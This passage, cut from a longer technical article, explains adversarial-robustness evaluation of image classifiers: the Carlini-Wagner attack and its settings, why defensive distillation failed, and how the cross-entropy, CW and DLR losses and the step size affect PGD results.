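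The probability gap seems to give a smaller distance than the logit gap, 3.22 against 3.47, but its mean covers only the 44% of attacks that succeeded, and those were probably the easier ones. The method for keeping pixels valid mattered less. With the logit gap and a random target, clipping after each step gave a distance of 3.41, slightly smaller than with the tanh variable.

Carlini and Wagner attribute the poor performance of some objectives to the size of their gradients. On a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. In a two-class case, a target that trails by 14 logits has a probability of about 0.0000008, and slightly narrowing the gap barely changes it. The same change in the gap affects the probability 300,000 times as much when the two classes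 are level, although the logit gap changes at the same rate in both places.

When the gradient of f varies this much, no fixed c works well both near the original image and near the adversarial example. The search moves away from the original only if c exceeds the inverse of f's gradient there. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the original and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a ratio of about half a million, which they round up to a million. A c of about a million, the average for f₄, gets the search moving, but once the gradient grows, the penalty far outweighs the distance term and the attack follows the steepest route to the boundary.

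They apply the same explanation to cross-entropy, and the gradients just quoted are for that objective. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the formula, though, because the gradient of −log pₜ with respect to the target's logit is close to its maximum magnitude when pₜ is near zero. A large gradient there would be consistent with the table, where cross-entropy gave longer distances but never failed.

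### What the attack showed about defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner built the attack to test defensive distillation, which Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues describe as the best defence of its time in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). The defender trains a network with a modified softmax that divides the logits by a temperature T, often 100, and labels the training images with that network's probabilities. The defender then trains a second network with the same architecture on those labels, again at temperature T, and uses it at temperature 1. The inventors of defensive distillation reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

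Carlini and Wagner found that the second network had compensated for the division by making its logits larger. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. Logits that large made the softmax gradients that older attacks followed round to zero. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the logits directly, and it succeeded on every image in all three norms. The table gives its mean ℓ2 distances.

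| Target label | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.36 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Random | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Hardest | 2.60 | 2.9 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no robustness. On CIFAR-10 the distances roughly doubled, but a distance of 0.60 is still tiny, equivalent to changing each of the 3,072 colour values by less than 3/255.

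Carlini and Wagner also tested the effect of the distillation temperature, T. The inventors of defensive distillation had seen attack success on MNIST fall from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner trained networks across the same range and found no relation between temperature and the mean distance from the original images to their adversarial examples (a correlation of −0.05). Raising T had made the older attacks fail more often without moving the adversarial examples any further away.

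### The settings one by one

The original paper, the original code and later libraries use different values for the attack's settings. The Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, a library that bases its version on Carlini's code, has smaller defaults for search steps, iterations and learning rate. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* uses the same values for all three.

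| Setting | Original paper | Original code | Perceptron defaults | How a poor value lengthens the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values of c tried | 20 | 9 | 5 | Too few leave c too high |
| Iterations per value of c | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Too few end the run early |
| Learning rate | Not stated | 0.01 | 0.005 | Too high is inaccurate; too low is too slow |
| Initial c | Not stated for ℓ2 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Matters when the search is short |
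| Confidence κ | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above 0, the attack goes past the boundary |

Multiplying the first two rows gives 200,000 gradient steps per image and target in the paper, 90,000 in the code and 5,000 in the library, though all three versions are called "the C&W attack".

Cutting the iterations often does little harm. Carlini and Wagner found that Adam came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 iterations 92% of the time. The other 8% of cases matter more in a robustness check, because images on which the search converges slowly may look robust when they aren't. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed a faster ℓ2 attack because C&W needs too many iterations to be practical for adversarial training.

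Benchmarks can give C&W far fewer steps than the original attack used. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, allowed every attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, or about 1,000 gradient steps, and C&W had to fit its whole search over c into that allowance. No ℓ2 version of C&W reached their top five on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. This ranking compares attacks under a tight limit and does not show how C&W performs at its original length. They also found that one version makes two backward passes per step when one is enough, which uses up the allowance faster. The follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), again reports that the same attack can perform very differently depending on the library.

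The learning rate sets the size of Adam's steps and is the setting most likely to distort a result. The documentation for Carlini's *nn_robust_attacks* (2016) describes every setting as a trade-off, where moving it in one direction makes the attack stronger but slower. For the learning rate, this holds only if the attack has as many iterations as it needs. If the number is fixed, an attack with a very small rate stops before it reaches the best solution. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues tried 96 combinations of settings for C&W in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019). They found that a learning rate ten times too high or too low cut the attack's performance almost in half, and larger errors made it fail completely. Using the same settings for every model, instead of tuning them for each, reduced performance by a further 16%.

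Even when well tuned, C&W sometimes overestimated robustness. On a distilled MNIST network, it reached a median ℓ2 distance of 1.09, close to the 1.07 of Brendel and colleagues' attack. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, C&W reached 3.24, while Brendel and colleagues' attack reached 1.15. A tester with only the C&W result would have concluded that half the images withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 3.24, almost three times the size the other attack needed. Researchers have since automated the tuning of minimum-distance attacks.

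The initial c matters less when the search has more steps. In the worked example, a search that starts at c = 10 has only come down to 0.625 after five runs, but it succeeds at c = 0.47 by its seventh, so the starting value hardly affects a search of nine runs. Carlini notes in the code that the initial constant is unimportant if the number of search steps is large.

The confidence κ sets how far the target's logit must lead all the others. With κ = 20, f keeps falling until that lead reaches 20, so the attack continues well past the decision boundary. Suppose the target trails by 12 logits and gains 8 for every unit of ℓ2 distance. With κ = 0 the attack stops at a distance of 12/8 = 1.5, and with κ = 20 it stops at 32/8 = 4. The code counts a run as a success only when it reaches the required lead, so it ignores closer images that the classifier already gets wrong. A distance found with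 κ above 0 therefore overstates robustness.

The extra margin helps the image fool other models. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data, attacked one and tested the resulting images on the other. Transfer success rose steadily with κ and levelled off near 100% at κ = 20. When the second network was distilled, reaching that level took κ = 40. They recommend that defenders run both a direct attack on the defended model and a transfer attack with high-confidence images built on an undefended one.

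Rounding also affects the distance. The attack works with continuous values, and its changes can be so small that rounding to whole 8-bit values undoes them. Carlini and Wagner round the result and, where this weakens the attack, adjust one pixel value at a time until it works again. A distance measured before rounding may be for an image that cannot be stored in an 8-bit file.

### From distances to robust accuracy

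Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images whose distance exceeds ε. An image that the classifier gets wrong without any attack has a distance of 0. Failed searches count as infinite distances, and leaving them out would make the model look weaker than the attack has shown. Suppose ten images have these ℓ2 distances:

0, 0.12, 0.21, 0.30, 0.38, 0.47, 0.55, 0.74, 0.96, 1.40

The second column of the table gives the robust accuracy at five budgets. The third gives the accuracy at the same budgets if a weaker search had made every distance 25% longer, which is about how much using cross-entropy lengthened distances in the 2016 comparison.

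| Budget ε (ℓ2) | Robust accuracy | With distances 25% too long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 70% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 10% |

At ε = 0 the result is ordinary accuracy. The median distance, here 0.425, is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to 50%, so a reported median gives one point on the curve. The distances have to be measured to the nearest wrong label. In the CIFAR-10 results above, the mean distance on the ordinary network was 0.33 for random targets and 0.17 for the easiest targets, so using random-target distances would greatly overstate robustness.

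A success rate of 100% reported without distances gives only the far end of the curve. An attack can reach 100% both on a model with a median distance of 0.01 and on one with a median of 5. Cinà and colleagues use success at unlimited ε only to check that an attack runs properly. In their CIFAR-10 tests, one library's ℓ1 version of APGD succeeded on 98.8% of images but scored 25.6% on their optimality measure. A score of 100% on that measure means matching the shortest distances that any attack found.

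Distances in different norms are not comparable. For an image with n values whose shortest ℓ2 distance is d₂, the shortest ℓ∞ distance can lie anywhere between d₂/√n and d₂. A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072, so a shortest ℓ2 distance of 0.33 is compatible with ℓ∞ distances from 1.5/255 to 84/255 and does not show whether an ℓ∞ attack can succeed at ε = 8/255. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, Brendel and colleagues report 57.1% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and a median ℓ2 distance of 0.75 under C&W. The second result means 50% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.75, which neither confirms nor contradicts the first because the budgets use different norms.

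Carlini and Wagner needed a different procedure for ℓ∞ because that norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient is zero for all the others. Their ℓ∞ attack penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes fall below it. A tester who wants ℓ∞ distances has to run this attack or repeat a fixed-budget attack such as PGD at several values of ε.

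## The Carlini-Wagner loss inside PGD

Testers who work with a fixed budget often keep only one part of the C&W attack, the logit gap, and put it into PGD in place of cross-entropy. For an image x with correct class y, the CW loss is

CW(x, y) = maxᵢ≠y zᵢ − z_y

The loss is negative while the classifier is right and positive once it is wrong. PGD-CW raises this loss with ordinary PGD steps inside a fixed ε. It has no constant c or tanh variable, and it does not try to shrink the perturbation.

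Many "CW" results come from PGD run with the CW loss. *MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of adversarial training that reuses old adversarial examples. Its "CW" column for CIFAR-10 comes from PGD with the CW loss, run for 40 iterations with α = 0.01 and ε = 8/255. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses PGD-20 with the same loss for its "CW" row. When a paper gives a "CW" accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget without further details, it probably means PGD-CW, because the usual C&W attack minimises an ℓ2 distance.

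### How the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

The case for changing the loss starts with the gradient of cross-entropy. In terms of the logits, the loss is

CE(x, y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Its derivative with respect to z_y is p_y − 1, and its derivative with respect to any other logit zᵢ is pᵢ. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the image:

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σᵢ≠y pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

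Since the probabilities sum to 1, 1 − p_y equals the sum of the other pᵢ, so the same gradient can take a more useful form:

∇ₓCE = Σᵢ≠y pᵢ ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y)

Cross-entropy therefore pushes up every wrong class relative to the correct one and weights each class by its probability. The CW gradient is one of these terms, the one for the highest wrong class r, with a weight of 1. If there are two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is p_r times the CW gradient, so PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign, would take identical steps with either loss.

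That holds in exact arithmetic, but networks usually run in single precision, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven significant digits and cannot store a positive number below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The table shows the consequences for two classes, where the margin m is z_y − z_r and p_r = 1/(1 + eᵐ).

| Margin | Exact p_r | Stored weight on z_y | Stored weight on z_r | CW weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
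| 5 | 6.7 × 10⁻³ | −6.7 × 10⁻³ | 6.7 × 10⁻³ | −1 and +1 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | −1 and +1 |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 | −1 and +1 |

At a margin of 5 the gradient is small, but this doesn't affect PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign. From a margin of about 17, p_y rounds to 1 in single precision, so p_y − 1 becomes exactly zero. At 20, for example, p_y is 0.999999998. The gradient then depends only on the rival's logit and not on the correct class's, which can already send the attack in a worse direction.

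At a margin of 110, the rival's probability is also too small to store. Every entry of the gradient is zero, and so is its sign, so no pixel changes. This happens above a margin of about 104, though gradients can reach zero at smaller margins because the network multiplies these weights by other small numbers on the way back to the pixels. PGD then returns the random point it started from, so five restarts test only five samples of random noise.

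The CW loss at the same point is −110. It contains no exponentials, so its weights stay at −1 and +1 however large the margin gets.

### Dividing the logits by a constant

Croce and Hein restored the gradients of Atzmon and colleagues' 2019 defence by dividing its logits. They tested divisors of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, each time running 100 iterations of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images at ε = 0.031. All four versions have the same true robust accuracy, but PGD had little effect on the original and succeeded on far more images once the logits were smaller. Dividing by 10, for example, reduces a margin of 110 to 11 and raises the rival class's probability to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, which single precision can represent.

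The constant that divides the logits also affects the direction of the attack. A very large divisor makes all the probabilities nearly equal, so the cross-entropy gradient approaches a plain average over all the wrong classes. As the logits grow, the most likely wrong class becomes much more probable than the others, and the gradient's direction approaches that of the CW loss until rounding destroys it.

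Margins can be large even without an unusual defence. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) found that many images on which FGSM failed against a small, ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had a loss below 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a margin above about 18. Large weights are enough to cause this, since doubling the weights and biases of the last layer doubles every margin.

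They tried to repair the attack in two ways, by dividing the logits and by aiming at the second most likely class instead of away from the correct one. Aiming at the second class generally worked better. At ε = 4/255, it cut the robust accuracy under PGD of a small CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation from 6.26% to 0.10%, and that of a VGG-11 network on TinyImageNet from 7.94% to 4.10%. They gave the unrepaired attack as many runs as the repaired one, so extra runs do not explain the drop. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced the problem. On the small network without batch normalisation, the repair lowered accuracy under PGD by 0.87 points when training used no weight decay and by 0.19 points when it did.

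### Changing only the loss

The 2020 comparison of PGD variants repeated every run with cross-entropy, the CW loss and DLR, a rescaled version of the CW loss. Everything else stayed the same, so the differences in the table come from the loss. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent for PGD with momentum and α = ε/4, on CIFAR-10 defences published between 2018 and 2020. The last row averages all 43 models, including those for other datasets.

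| Model | No attack | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 78.94 | 40.21 | 50.03 |
| Pang and colleagues (2020), no adversarial training | 93.52 | 85.72 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Pang and colleagues (2020), with adversarial training | 80.89 | 56.01 | 44.36 | 44.87 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.81 | 45.77 | 46.30 |
| Alayrac and colleagues | 86.46 | 60.58 | 61.61 | 63.00 |
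| Average of 43 models | | 54.84 | 50.42 | 50.47 |

On Atzmon's defence, cross-entropy gave 78.94% at all three step sizes, with and without momentum. This is expected if the gradient is zero, because multiplying it by a larger α still gives zero. The CW loss gave between 40.21% and 42.30% in the same six runs.

Pang's 2020 model without adversarial training is one of the weakest defences, with almost no robustness. But it scored about 86% at every setting when attacked with the cross-entropy loss, higher than any other CIFAR-10 model in the comparison.

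Reported robustness was 4.42 points lower on average with the CW loss than with cross-entropy, but three quarters of the total gap comes from three models: Atzmon's, Pang's and an MNIST defence that fell from 20.27% to zero. The median model's figure fell by only 0.36 points. The CW loss gave the lower figure on 26 models and cross-entropy on the other 17, including Alayrac's and Mądry's. Replacing cross-entropy with the CW loss would have raised the reported robustness of those 17, but never by more than 1.33 points, so the CW loss was the safer choice for a tester who could run only one.

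The CW loss gives lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy more often on newer models, though usually by a small margin. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, attacked 25 defences with plain PGD, using 100 iterations, α = ε/4 and no restarts. The CW loss gave the lower robust accuracy on 22 defences, cross-entropy did on two, and they tied on one.

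Antoniou and colleagues ran the first 50 iterations on cross-entropy and the last 50 on the CW loss, continuing from the point the first half had reached. This gave lower robust accuracy on all 25 models than either loss alone with the same total number of iterations.

| Model | Cross-entropy | CW | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 52.24 | 52.59 | 50.29 |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion, CIFAR-10 | 47.14 | 46.62 | 44.56 |
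| Addepalli and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 56.00 | 51.88 | 51.45 |
| Salman and colleagues, ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 38.78 | 37.62 | 35.30 |

The average gain over the better single loss was 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet. Alternating between the CW and DLR losses gained almost nothing, which Antoniou and colleagues attribute to how similar the two are. Cross-entropy and the CW loss differ enough to be useful together, and a tester with more compute can run a full attack with each and combine the results.

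### Following one rival at a time

Rounding explains the large failures of cross-entropy, but cross-entropy sometimes outperforms the CW loss because of the other difference between their gradients. At each step, the CW loss targets only the wrong class that currently has the highest logit, and the attack may be unable to reach that class within the budget.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, illustrate this with an input that has a single value. The same situation with invented numbers goes as follows. The attack can shift the input by δ, between −1 and 1, and class 0 is correct. The gaps to the two wrong classes are

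z₁ − z₀ = 0.4 δ − 0.6

z₂ − z₀ = −0.8 δ − 0.6

The attack can never succeed with class 1, because that class's gap is still −0.2 at δ = 1. It can succeed with class 2, whose gap is +0.2 at δ = −1. If PGD-CW starts at a positive δ, class 1 has the larger gap, so the attack moves towards δ = 1 and gets stuck there. It succeeds only from a negative start, so half of all random starts fail, and two restarts find the error 75% of the time.

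Cross-entropy depends on both classes. The gap for class 2 is twice as steep, so PGD with cross-entropy moves towards δ = −1 from any start below 0.58 and succeeds from 79% of starts. If the logits were ten times larger, class 1 would dominate the sum at almost every positive δ, and the success rate would drop to 53%. An attack that targets class 2 succeeds from every start.

Gowal and colleagues repeated the experiment on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. With two restarts, ordinary PGD found an error in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. When only one of the two wrong classes was within reach, the rate was 92.39%. They point out that good classifiers leave few wrong classes within reach, so a loss that follows one wrong class tends to do worst on the models where a strong test matters most.

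Their remedy, MultiTargeted, runs PGD separately for each wrong class t, maximising zₜ − z_y. On a linear classifier, this difference is a linear function of the input, so PGD can reach its maximum from any start, and the highest maximum across the classes is the true worst case. The guarantee extends to any network that is linear within the allowed set. Deep networks are not exactly linear there, but Gowal and colleagues found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models come close.

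They compared MultiTargeted with the best ordinary PGD they could tune, giving both the same number of gradient computations. MultiTargeted lowered robust accuracy from 44.51% to 44.05% on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, and from 53.70% to 53.07% on a model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that trades some accuracy on clean images for robustness. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, ordinary PGD did better, lowering robust accuracy to 88.21% compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. That network is far from linear near its test images, so varying the starting points helped more than varying the targets.

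The choice of target also changed a ranking on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues tested two ResNet-152 networks, one with extra layers meant to remove adversarial noise. The network with the extra layers looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two looked about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

The number of runs rises with the number of classes, from nine on CIFAR-10 to 999 on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues reduce it by targeting only the wrong classes with the highest logits, and two such targets were enough to beat ordinary PGD on all their ImageNet models. Gao and colleagues also start with the most likely wrong class, and they stop as soon as a run succeeds. They report that this takes 76% less time on CIFAR-10 and 98.5% less on CIFAR-100 than trying every class.

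Gao and colleagues also list attack success rates for all three approaches under PGD-20. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 48.27% for cross-entropy, 49.13% for the CW loss and 51.36% for separate targets. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they were 41.89%, 45.08% and 47.56%, in the same order. Separate targets require several runs per image, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

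### The DLR loss

The CW loss also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the loss by 100, although no decision changes. Croce and Hein warned that a defence could in principle use an extreme scale to hide its gradients from this loss too. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss removes the scale by dividing one logit gap by another:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃)

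Here z_π₁ and z_π₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the earlier picture of a cat, with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for ship, the DLR loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 + 1) = −0.33. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves it at −0.33, but changes the CW loss from −1 to −100 and makes the cross-entropy gradient almost zero. After the attack that shifted the logits to 1.4, 1.6 and −1, the DLR loss is 0.2/2.6 = 0.08, which is positive because the model now misclassifies the picture. The formula needs at least three classes.

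In an ℓ∞ attack, a constant scale rarely affects the CW loss in practice, because the sign function removes it. The DLR loss behaves differently mainly because its denominator changes with the image. Let a = z_y − z_π₂ be the gap between the correct class and the best rival, and b = z_y − z_π₃ the gap to the third class. While the image is still correctly classified, the loss is −a/b, and the quotient rule gives a gradient in the direction

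−∇ₓa + (a/b) ∇ₓb

The CW loss would use −∇ₓa alone. With the ratio loss, if the second and third classes have equal logits, then a/b = 1 and the correct class's logit cancels out of the gradient. The attack then raises the second class relative to the third without directly lowering the correct one.

This may be one reason why the DLR loss was often slightly weaker. In Antoniou and colleagues' tests with plain PGD, it gave a higher robust accuracy than the CW loss on all 25 models. On Atzmon's defence, PGD without momentum at α = ε/10 gave a robust accuracy of 57.45% with the DLR loss and 40.37% with the CW loss. On some defences, the CW loss was weaker. For one that Wang and Zhang published in 2019, PGD with momentum and α = ε/4 gave 48.62% with the DLR loss and 65.76% with the CW loss.

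Croce and Hein chose the DLR loss because it did better than the CW loss in the worst case. When they compared the best run for each loss on each model, the CW loss was up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss and never more than five points better. Average robust accuracy hardly differs between the two losses for PGD with momentum. For APGD, it is 48.53% with the DLR loss, 49.46% with the CW loss and 54.00% with cross-entropy, where a lower figure means a stronger attack.

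### Targeted DLR

The plain DLR loss still follows only the best rival. Croce and Hein therefore made a targeted version, which replaces the best rival with a chosen class t:

Targeted-DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − zₜ) / (z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2)

The fourth-highest logit keeps the loss from becoming constant when an attack targets the third-ranked class of a correctly classified image. With the old denominator, the loss would divide z_y − z_π₃ by itself, so it would be −1 everywhere and its gradient would be zero.

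They compared the two versions inside APGD. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for three CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255. Mądry's and Engstrom's use ordinary adversarial training, and Alayrac's also uses more training data. On all three, PGD with momentum and α = ε/4 had been a stronger attack with cross-entropy than with the CW loss.

| Model | Untargeted DLR | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|
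| Mądry and colleagues | 46.03 | 44.28 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 52.65 | 49.32 |
| Alayrac and colleagues | 62.03 | 56.27 |

The untargeted attack had five runs of 100 iterations and the targeted attack had nine, one per wrong class, so the comparison slightly favours targeting. The extra runs are unlikely to account for all of the 5.76-point drop in robust accuracy on Alayrac's model. Cross-entropy, the CW loss and the untargeted DLR loss had all left that model with robust accuracy of about 60% or more, while the full AutoAttack lowered it to 56.03%. The choice of untargeted loss mattered much less there than whether the attack targeted each wrong class.

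Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeting the attack lowered measured robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. The largest drops were about 12 points, including one on a feature-scattering defence. On MNIST, targeting raised measured robust accuracy for six of nine models, which agrees with Gowal and colleagues' result on Mądry's MNIST network.

Gao and colleagues question whether a targeted attack needs the rescaling. They tried seven ways of scaling the gap between the target and the correct class on CIFAR-10, and using the raw logits caused the most misclassifications, more than Targeted-DLR. Other scalings still succeeded on some images where the raw logits failed, so the researchers suggest running several when computing time allows.

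AutoAttack uses the targeted DLR loss in one of its APGD runs and untargeted cross-entropy in the other. Cross-entropy has an advantage against randomised defences, whose output for the same image can vary from one evaluation to the next. It keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class, so the model is more likely to misclassify the image again when it is re-evaluated. In all nine of Croce and Hein's tests on such defences, accuracy under APGD was lower with cross-entropy than with untargeted DLR. For example, on the CIFAR-10 model JEM-10 at ε = 8/255, accuracy was 11.69% with cross-entropy and 15.88% with untargeted DLR.

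### Loss comparisons since 2025

Some new PGD evaluations still use cross-entropy as the loss, including Durgule's from 2026. Mahdi and colleagues report PGD results with both cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner loss, alongside AutoAttack results, for six ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10. The adversarial training methods they cover include TRADES, MART, which gives more weight to misclassified examples, and HAT, which tries to avoid needlessly large margins.

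| Training method | PGD-40, five restarts | PGD-CW, 40 iterations | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.17 | 48.36 | 45.83 |
| TRADES | 51.72 | 49.90 | 48.84 |
| MART | 52.71 | 48.84 | 47.22 |
| HAT | 49.93 | 48.65 | 47.41 |
| MemLoss with TRADES | 52.97 | 50.89 | 49.79 |
| MemLoss with HAT | 52.22 | 50.59 | 49.24 |

The two PGD columns differ in restarts as well as in the loss, so they do not isolate the effect of the loss as the 2020 comparison did. Mahdi and colleagues mention no restarts for PGD-CW, which puts it at a disadvantage, but it still gave the lower figure on five of the six models. On the sixth, standard adversarial training, its figure was 0.19 points higher.

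The ranking of the defences changes too. MART is 0.99 points ahead of TRADES under ordinary PGD, but 1.06 points behind under PGD-CW and 1.62 points behind under AutoAttack. MART's lead over standard adversarial training is 4.54 points under ordinary PGD, 0.48 under PGD-CW and 1.39 under AutoAttack. PGD-CW is closer than ordinary PGD to AutoAttack in both comparisons, but its robust accuracy is still 1.1 to 2.5 points higher than AutoAttack's on every model in the table.

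## Step size

The step size α determines how far PGD moves each pixel in the direction set by the loss and the momentum term. A step size that is too small or too large raises the reported robust accuracy.

### How far the attack can reach

In an ℓ∞ attack, the sign function gives every step the same length, so after T iterations a pixel is at most αT from where it started. An attack that starts at the original image can touch the edge of the allowed set only if

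αT ≥ ε

A pixel that has to cross from one edge to the other needs αT ≥ 2ε.

Suppose a tester sets ε = 8/255, α = 0.5/255 and T = 10 and starts from the original image. No pixel can move by more than 5/255, so the attack effectively has a budget of 5/255. Its result is a valid but weak upper bound on robust accuracy at 8/255. Raising ε to 16/255 would not change any step, so the reported accuracy would stay the same.

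A random start only partly solves this. If αT = ε, a pixel that moves up at every step reaches the upper edge only if it started in the upper half of its range. Averaged over all starting points, its final perturbation is 0.75ε.

Some adversarial examples lie well inside the allowed set, so an attack can succeed without reaching the edge. But on a linear model, the worst perturbation puts every pixel at the edge, and Gowal and colleagues found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are close to linear within the allowed set. An attack that can't reach the edge is therefore likely to miss the worst perturbations on adversarially trained models, which are the ones testers most want to measure.

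### Tying the step size to the iteration count

MI-FGSM sets α = ε/T, so a pixel can move at most ε from its starting value, and it reaches the edge of the allowed range only if it moves in the same direction at every step. With T = 10, a pixel that moves up for three steps and then down for seven ends at −0.4ε, even though the later gradients all pointed towards −ε. Extra iterations do not help because α shrinks in proportion, so a pixel that reverses 30% of the way through ends at −0.4ε whether T is 10 or 1,000.

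The rule α = 2.5ε/T allows more movement, up to 2.5ε in total over T steps. *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) uses it with T = 10 to test image classifiers that learned partly from a model for event cameras, which record only changes in brightness. The table compares the two rules for a pixel that starts at its original value, moves up and reverses once during a ten-step run.

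| Pixel reverses after | Final position, α = ε/T | Final position, α = 2.5ε/T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −0.8ε | −ε |
| 3 steps | −0.4ε | −ε |
| 5 steps | 0 | −0.25ε |
| 7 steps | +0.4ε | +0.25ε |
| Never | +ε | +ε |

With the larger step, the pixel still reaches the correct edge after an early reversal, but neither rule can correct a reversal late in the run.

Kihara and colleagues call the rule conventional and say that it overshoots slightly, so that the projection takes effect at every step. This is almost certainly true of the image as a whole. At α = 0.25ε with a random start, about one pixel in eight is already close enough to the edge ahead for the first step to overshoot it. It is not true of each pixel, because a pixel needs four steps to reach the edge from its original value and up to eight from a random start. A better argument for the rule is that its steps add up to 2.5ε, enough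 to cross the whole range with 0.5ε to spare.

Because α scales with ε, the reach was 2.5 times the budget at all three budgets tested, from 0.25/255 to 1/255. Other testers set α to a fixed fraction of ε, so the reach grows with T. Durgule, for example, used α = 0.25ε with 20 steps, which gives a reach of 5ε.

### When the steps are too large

In ordinary gradient ascent, the steps get shorter as the slope flattens near a maximum. The sign function removes this effect, so a pixel close to its best value still moves by the full α. It overshoots the maximum, the gradient changes sign, and the next step moves it back.

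The next table shows one pixel's position, in units of ε, over six steps from its original value. In this invented example, the loss is highest when the pixel is 0.33ε above that value.

| Step size | Positions after steps 1 to 6 | Closest distance to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| ε/40 | 0.025, 0.05, 0.075, 0.1, 0.125, 0.15 | 0.18 |
| ε/10 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.03 |
| ε/4 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.08 |
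| 2ε | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.67 |

With α = ε/40, the pixel runs out of steps before it reaches the peak. With ε/10 and ε/4, it eventually alternates between two points, one on each side of the peak, and these points are closer to the peak when α is smaller. With 2ε, it jumps between the edges and never gets as close to the peak as it was at the start.

At α = 2ε, every step of PGD without momentum puts each pixel on an edge of its range, so the attack turns into a repeated form of FGSM:

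xₜ₊₁ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y))

(This ignores pixels near black or white and pixels with a gradient of zero.) The only difference from FGSM is that the gradient comes from the previous attacked image instead of the original. As with FGSM, each jump may go so far that the gradient is a poor guide to the loss there.

### A step-size test on network traffic

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, July 2026) shows how insufficient reach can affect a reported result. Rajhans and Khawarev tested a small neural network that separates attacks from normal network traffic, using the UNSW-NB15 dataset. They rescaled every feature to have a standard deviation of 1, so ε = 0.3 lets the attacker change each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

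They summarise robustness over a range of budgets in one number, the robustness index:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max

Acc(ε) is the accuracy under an attack with budget ε, so the index is the average height of the accuracy curve. If accuracy were 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40 at budgets of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the index would be 0.63. For a given model, a higher index means a weaker attack.

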